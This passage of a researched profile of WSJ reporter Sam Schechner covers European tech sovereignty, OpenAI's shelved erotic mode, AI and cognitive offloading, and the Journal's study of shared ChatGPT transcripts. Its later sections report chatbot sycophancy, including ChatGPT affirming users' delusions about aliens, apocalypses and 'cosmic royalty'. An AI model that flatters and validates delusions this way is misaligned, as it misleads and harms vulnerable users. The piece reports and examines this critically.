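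Officials who favour the change worry partly about American law, which can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate that he could not guarantee the company would never have to hand over French data. Some Europeans also fear that the American government could order companies to cut off a service during a political dispute.

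Video calling is a fairly easy place to start, because the technology is mature and a government can tell its staff what to use. It can't do the same for private companies, which will keep buying American software if it works better or costs less. AI is harder still, since a model that was competitive last year may not be now. Mistral has the best chance of any European company, but its $14 billion valuation was less than a tenth of the $183 billion Fortune reported for Anthropic in September 2025.

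The podcast introduced Schechner as a "WSJ tech reporter", and his Bluesky profile has a similar title and the line "All copy human-generated." He probably still works in Paris, though the latest firm evidence is from May 2025.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In 2026 he also covered decisions inside American AI companies. In March the Journal reported that OpenAI's advisers on well-being had warned it against letting ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. Altman had announced the feature on X in October 2025 without telling his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of the Journal's story. OpenAI had introduced its board of well-being advisers hours before his announcement.

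Altman defended the plan as a matter of adult freedom, writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". He had also suggested that erotic content would help growth and revenue. The planned version allowed erotic text but not images, voice or video. OpenAI had postponed the launch by the time the Journal's story appeared, citing other priorities, but it insisted that the feature was still coming.

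Later that month OpenAI shelved it indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. It's hard to say how much the advisers' warning influenced the decision. OpenAI also closed its video app Sora that week and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, so it may have been cutting back anyway.

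## What chatbots do to their users

Most of Schechner's reporting on AI is about companies and governments. In April 2025 he wrote an essay about AI's effect on himself, *How I Realized AI Was Making Me Stupid—and What I Do Now*. Later that year he reported on people who had lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots.

### The French emails

The essay begins with a basketball coach who kept missing sessions at the recreation centre where Schechner's son played. Schechner explained the problem to ChatGPT in English, asked for an email in French, changed a few words and sent it. He told WNYC that the next day the centre sent him a long apology and found a new coach, and that after that he "was hooked".

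Schechner was soon using ChatGPT to summarise legal documents and even to text friends, according to RNZ. After a few months he noticed he was struggling to find French words that used to come easily. He could have written the messages himself but preferred not to, and he came to see the habit as "seductive, but also dangerous".

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using a tool, from written notes to a chatbot, to do work the mind would otherwise do. Schechner told WNYC that people have always done it, because the brain is very good at figuring things out but can't hold much in working memory. A shopping list leaves room to think about something else, but people get worse at whatever they stop practising.

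Schechner himself raises the obvious objection that this is an old worry. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who is offered the invention of writing and replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks on a page instead of their memories. The king may have been right about memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get it back. If AI turns out the same way, letting one's French get a little rusty is a small loss.

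Schechner said on WNYC that how much losing a skill matters depends on the skill. The only phone number he remembers is the one from his childhood, and that doesn't bother him. He thought losing the ability to read or to put ideas into words would be much worse, though he admitted that as a writer he might be biased.

The distinction seems right, but his own case falls between the two. He was losing some ease in a second language, and nothing suggests that his English suffered. The essay's larger worry is justified only if the same thing happens to people who hand over writing and thinking in their first language, and his experience is only a hint that it might.

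He cites several studies to fill that gap. One, published in the journal *Societies* in January 2025, linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, especially among younger people. In another, Microsoft researchers surveyed office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Both findings are correlations, so they may partly reflect that people who dislike thinking critically are quicker to leave it to AI. Luke from Brooklyn, one of the WNYC callers, gave an example of this problem when he said he had tried to manage without map apps and discovered that he was simply bad at directions.

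Schechner changed some habits. He sometimes turns off his GPS, and on holiday he studies the map first and then navigates by landmarks, which he says helps him remember what he has driven through. Lehrer asked him whether small mental chores were worth doing for their own sake. Schechner thought they were if they were close to something you cared about. For example, writing menial emails might help you write your novel.

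### The Wharton experiment

The best evidence in the essay comes from a randomised trial, which avoids Luke's problem because participants get the AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tutors on nearly 1,000 maths students at a high school in Turkey. Several of the researchers were at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The trial ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered around 15% of the term's maths, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

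In each session the students solved practice problems and then took a test without help. One group practised with only their notes and textbook. A second could also use "GPT Base", which worked much like the ChatGPT of the time and would give an answer if asked. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. (These are relative differences in grades, not percentage points.) Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the unrestricted GPT Base as a "crutch".

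So the harm depended heavily on how the researchers set up the chatbot. But even the better version didn't help on the test, despite its large advantage on the practice problems. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions worked very well. Students who had used GPT Base did worse on the test but didn't think they had. Schechner noticed his French slipping, but other people may not notice when their own skills decline.

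The trial differs from his situation because the students were learning material they hadn't mastered, while he was neglecting a skill he already had. It also covered only a few hours of one subject, so it can't show what years of heavy use would do. Later randomised trials of AI tutors don't settle the question. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported higher maths scores in Sierra Leone, while Liu and colleagues reported lower final grades at an American university.

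*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, also found that maths students learned less with AI. The researcher Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing, science and everything else. Schechner fears much the same thing, though for writing it is still mostly a guess.

### 96,000 conversations

Chatbots can please people by agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Sycophancy about a mediocre business plan is merely irritating, but it can be dangerous when a user believes he has been chosen to save the world.

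By the summer of 2025, Schechner had been talking to academics and medical staff about people who seemed to have developed delusions while using chatbots. Some called this "AI psychosis", an informal label rather than a diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) also reported the terms "AI delusions" and "spirals", which have the advantage of not sounding like diagnoses.

Then he heard that a very large number of ChatGPT conversations might be public on the web. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link, and for a time they could also tick a box that let search engines list the page. OpenAI removed that option around the beginning of August 2025, after it became clear that people had exposed some very personal material. Schechner enlisted Sam Kessler, a data reporter in New York, to find and collect the conversations.

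The Journal collected about 96,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared between May 2023 and August 2025. It picked out the unusually long ones and reviewed more than 100 of them. Dozens had delusional characteristics, according to the article excerpts in Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*.

In one conversation of hundreds of queries, ChatGPT said it was in contact with extraterrestrials and called the user a "Starseed" from the planet Lyra. In another, from late July 2025, it predicted that the Antichrist would unleash a financial apocalypse within two months and said that biblical giants were preparing to emerge from underground. It also told someone, "You're not crazy. You're cosmic royalty in human skin".

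Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, explained to the Journal how a conversation might get that far. The user offers a fantastical idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the two amplify it as they go back and forth. This was also a good reason to look at long conversations, because a chatbot bases its answers partly on what has already been said. Once both sides have treated the planet Lyra as real for a few hours, the next answer will probably do so too. Later that August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

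As with the phone apps in 2019, the reporters were testing a product from outside, and their evidence is about as strong. The transcripts show what ChatGPT wrote, so nobody has to rely on a distressed user's memory or the company's assurances. They are much weaker evidence of what the users were thinking. The Journal sensibly wrote that the users "appeared to believe" the claims, since some of them could have been writing fiction or seeing how far the chatbot would go.

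The transcripts can't show how common the problem is, either. The reporters found dozens of delusional conversations among roughly 100, but they had chosen those 100 for their length, and delusional conversations tend to be long. Nor can the dozens be treated as a share of all 96,000, because nobody read most of those closely. Even a full count would cover only conversations that people had shared. Someone who thinks he has discovered a new law of physics may be keener than most to share his conversation, while someone who thinks the government is after him may be much less keen, and it's hard to know which effect is larger.

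Users had created the public links to their chats themselves, though many probably didn't expect a newspaper to read them. The chats were therefore not strictly leaked, despite the title of Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. The collection also wasn't random, although Landymore called it a "random assortment".

Showing that ChatGPT made people delusional is harder still, because researchers would need to know what those people were like beforehand and what would have happened to them without it. A transcript usually starts with the user's first message, and the user may already have been ill by then. The illness may also have led to a long conversation that then made the illness worse.

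The Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group, told the Journal that it had collected 59 cases and that the number seemed to be growing. Some of that growth may have come from publicity. Michigan Public interviewed a man named James, who still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across a New York Times article about someone else's delusions. He recognised himself in it and contacted a support group it mentioned. Without the article, his delusion might never have been counted.

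A few days before the Journal's article, OpenAI admitted that in rare cases ChatGPT "fell short at recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It said it was developing better ways to detect distress and would prompt users to take breaks. It had hired a clinical psychiatrist that March. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the company was consulting more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries and that its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic.

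Anthropic announced that week that it had changed Claude's standing instructions so that the chatbot would point out errors and missing evidence in users' theories and avoid reinforcing the beliefs of anyone who seemed manic or psychotic. The company's Frontier Red Team, which Schechner had watched at work the year before, tested for more spectacular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but here the harm came from ordinary people using the product roughly as its makers intended.

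### What the doctors saw

In December 2025, Schechner and Julie Jargon, the Journal's family and technology columnist, reported that a growing number of psychiatrists thought chatbots might be linked to psychosis. Over the previous nine months, doctors had seen or reviewed the files of dozens of patients who developed symptoms after long, delusion-filled conversations with AI.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 12 such patients in hospital and three more in an outpatient clinic. He thought the chatbot didn't necessarily introduce the delusion, but helped sustain it by treating what the patient said as true and repeating it back.

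Sakata had already told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in August that he had admitted a dozen people that year. Most had told him about their conversations with AI, and some showed him the transcripts on their phones. If the hospital figure was up to date in December, it had not risen in four months, which doesn't suggest a rapidly growing epidemic there. But one psychiatrist's patients are far too few to establish a trend either way.

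People have long had delusions about technology, and psychiatrists are used to patients who believe that the television is speaking to them. The doctors told Schechner and Jargon that chatbots were different because they took part in the delusion. Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer the user, agree and supply further details.

The article's most detailed case was a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that ChatGPT was letting her communicate with her dead brother. She needed hospital treatment twice. Her doctors described the case in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a medical journal paper named after one of the chatbot's reassurances. Hers was probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

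OpenAI pointed out that the woman had described herself as prone to magical thinking, was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had gone for long periods without sleep. This was a fair reply about the cause, since Sakata had himself listed drug use and sleep deprivation among the possible triggers of psychosis. It is less convincing as a defence of the product, because plenty of people take stimulants and sleep badly, and a chatbot should be safe for them too. OpenAI also told the Journal that it was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to help outside the chat.

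The psychiatrists saw a connection between chatbot use and psychosis but would not yet say that chatbots caused psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Most users have no such trouble.

The transcripts could not show how common the problem might be, but the article included an estimate from OpenAI that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is about 560,000 of its more than 800 million weekly users. It is alarming for a chatbot to be agreeing with so many people in that state, but the figure is very little evidence about cause. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so any group of 800 million people would probably include more than two million with the condition. It would be more useful to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots heavily, which OpenAI's figure doesn't do.

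### The awards entry

The Journal entered its reporting on the subject for the 2026 Online Journalism Awards. The entry makes it fairly clear who did what, unlike the Pulitzer for the Musk series. In the Online News Association's *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Journal credits Jargon with the July 2025 profile of Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who went to hospital with psychosis after ChatGPT persuaded him that he'd made a scientific breakthrough. Schechner thought of looking for the public transcripts, and Kessler helped him find and collect them.

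Jargon and Kessler then reported on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with a ChatGPT persona he called "Bobby". Jargon also followed a tip to the case of Jonathan Gavalas, who took his own life after falling in love with a persona of Google's Gemini. The Journal does not mention Schechner in its account of either case. The Journal does place him in its Paris bureau, which is more recent evidence of where he works than his May 2025 radio interview.

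Newspapers write these entries to win, and the Journal claimed too much in two places. It called the August investigation the first deep look at AI psychosis in the mainstream press, but The New York Times had published Kashmir Hill's long article on the subject that June. The Journal also argued that similarities among the transcripts demonstrated a potential risk in the chatbot's "basic programming". The similarities make a common cause plausible, but the reporters were looking for conversations of this kind, so some resemblance is to be expected.

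*Congratulations to the finalists of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (Online News Association, 2026) lists the entry as a finalist for technology reporting by a large newsroom, alongside Reuters and The Washington Post. The association was due to announce the winner on 3 September. The list published that day, in McGregor's *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026), has no winner for technology reporting. It also leaves the AI innovation prize blank, so the omission doesn't show whether the Journal won.

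### Research and lawsuits in 2026

In April 2026, Stanford researchers who had analysed 19 conversations reported that delusions spiralled when chatbots validated them and failed to push back as a person would, according to CBS News. Psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford have also begun a study of chat logs that may help separate cause from effect. In October, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.
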